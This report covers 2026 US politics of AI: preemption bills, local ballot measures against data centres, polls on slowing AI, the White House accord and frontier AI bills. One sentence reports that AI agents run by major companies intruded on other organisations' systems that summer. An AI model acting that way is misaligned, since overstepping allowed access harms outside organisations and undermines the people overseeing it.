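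The idea returned the next summer in a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to set binding safety standards and let states go further, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By December none of the three main bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Voters' views on the freeze had been fairly steady over the same 18 months, so something else must explain much of the shift. In its letter, the coalition pointed to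 that summer's AI incidents and to whistleblowers.

### Data centres

People object more strongly to a data centre nearby than to data centres elsewhere. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 60% opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. Among Democrats, 64% opposed a local data centre, as did 63% of independents and 52% of Republicans.

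Opposition to local data centres had grown by the elections of 3 November, at least among people who voted. Lundry (2026) reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that 76% of voters in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. NBC's exit poll also found 76% opposed.

On the same day voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to restrict them won 46. Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counted about 260,000 votes, of which 73% went to the restrictive side. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 measures, with all but two going against data centres. The support for restriction depended on what the measure did:

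| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules that never mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

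Councils had often decided against the majority. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out their village's agreement for two data centres and a gas plant by a similar margin.

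These votes are the clearest case of opinion deciding an outcome, because the voters made the decision themselves. They are less informative about national opinion, since many were held only because residents organised to get a measure on the ballot, and so they come disproportionately from places where opposition was already strong.

It is harder to tell whether data centres also decided who won office. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a national survey by the firm TrueDot.ai, 3% named data centres as their most important issue. TrueDot also randomly split respondents to test two ways of asking about data centres. When asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other group was first asked whether those positions had mattered at all,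 and only people who said yes were asked how much. In that group, the total was 33%. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the survey, but the random split makes the 24-point effect of the wording credible.

Evidence from the campaigns is also mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

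Texas offers the best evidence that opinion moved a politician. Governor Greg Abbott at first supported data centres. According to *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he changed course in 2026 as concern about their use of resources spread. He directed regulators in June to make data centres pay for their energy infrastructure, stopped approving new grid connections in August, and later paused new permits until audits were complete. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this "nothing more than an election year stunt". If she was right, Abbott was responding to voters.

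Hinojosa won after promising a moratorium on data centre construction. Amy Acton in Ohio and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia also won governorships after promising pauses, though Acton's would exempt developers who paid their utility costs in full, used union labour and met environmental standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez also credits the Democratic victories to living costs, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 12 of the 34 governors elected by then supported a ban or moratorium, and warned that such promises still depend on legislatures and regulators.

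All this may have more to do with household bills than with AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harms from AI. Lundry concluded that voters treated data centres as the part of the rising cost of living that they could see and vote against.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as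 too divided to act on its own.

Polls in the following two weeks found majorities for slowing. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, gives the wording of both:

- CBS News and YouGov asked from 16 to 18 September what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development. In reply, 12% chose stopping, 43% slowing down, 37% the current pace and 7% speeding up.
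- Quinnipiac asked from 24 to 27 September about "powerful AI systems" and offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated". Here 30% chose stopping, 47% slowing down, 14% the current pace and 5% moving faster.

Quinnipiac's total for stopping or slowing is 22 points higher, probably in part because its answer options included a reason for the halt and a condition for ending it.

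Party differences help explain why Trump could refuse. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 58% of independents wanted companies to slow or stop, but only 41% of Republicans did. A president who listened mainly to his own party's voters would have found no majority for a slowdown.

Trump may also have influenced those voters. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Hendrix reports that in the same pollsters' survey of 2 to 5 October, the figures were 82% and 59%. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 23 over a summer in which, according to The Washington Post, Democrats attacked the administration for resisting regulation. The June poll covered all adults and the October poll only registered voters, so part of the change may come from the samples. If most of it is real, voters were following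 their parties while politicians were reading the polls.

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The accord was a partial shift for Trump, who had dismissed the warnings. It came five weeks before an election, when 67% of adults disapproved of his performance on AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune. The White House was also under pressure independently of the polls, because AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems that summer. The companies had their own reasons to prefer voluntary commitments to laws.

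By early December, Congress had passed none of its three main bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Notable powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
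| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on pace |

The election probably did not inspire these bills, though it may have made them bolder. The SAFE sponsors announced their outline on 19 November, 16 days after the vote (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That is very little time to plan so broad a law, and an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act existed in June. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

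Companies are lobbying over the details. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A company's leader can thus publicly call for a slower pace while its staff propose milder rules than those Congress is considering.

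### Whom could a voter choose?

A voter who wanted slower AI in November 2026 had no obvious party to vote for. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and similar shares trusted the Republicans more and the Democrats more, as Labow found. The Democrats were closer to the majority on regulation, but few voters gave them credit for it.

Voters had little more choice on data centres. Of the 393 winning candidates for Congress whom Data Center Watch examined, only three actively supported data centre development without also backing some restriction. When nearly every candidate favours some kind of regulation, voters cannot use their vote to reward that position, and the winner learns little about how strict the rules should be. The parties did differ on bans and moratoriums, which 23% of winning Democrats and 3% of winning Republicans favoured.

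The United States holds no national referendums, so people who want slower AI have to express that view through candidates who also have positions on prices, war and immigration. Local ballot measures avoid this problem by letting people vote on a single issue.

### Does any law slow AI development?

American laws passed by early December 2026 regulate how people use AI, what developers must disclose, or where companies may build. California's SB 53 is a disclosure law, so a company that publishes its safety plan may train its next model as fast as before. The deepfake and labelling bills that Newsom signed in 2024 apply to what people make with AI.

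Local bans on data centres could slow development indirectly, since training the largest models takes enormous computing power. A ban in one town mostly moves the project to another. In eight large North American markets, a record 7,481 megawatts of data centre capacity was under construction in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. A long statewide halt in Texas would matter more, because under one forecast the state will have nearly 30% of American capacity by 2028. Even then, companies could build in other states or abroad, or switch some of their existing computers from serving customers to training.

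The SAFE AI Act is the first of the bills to address pace directly. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house, including many Republicans.
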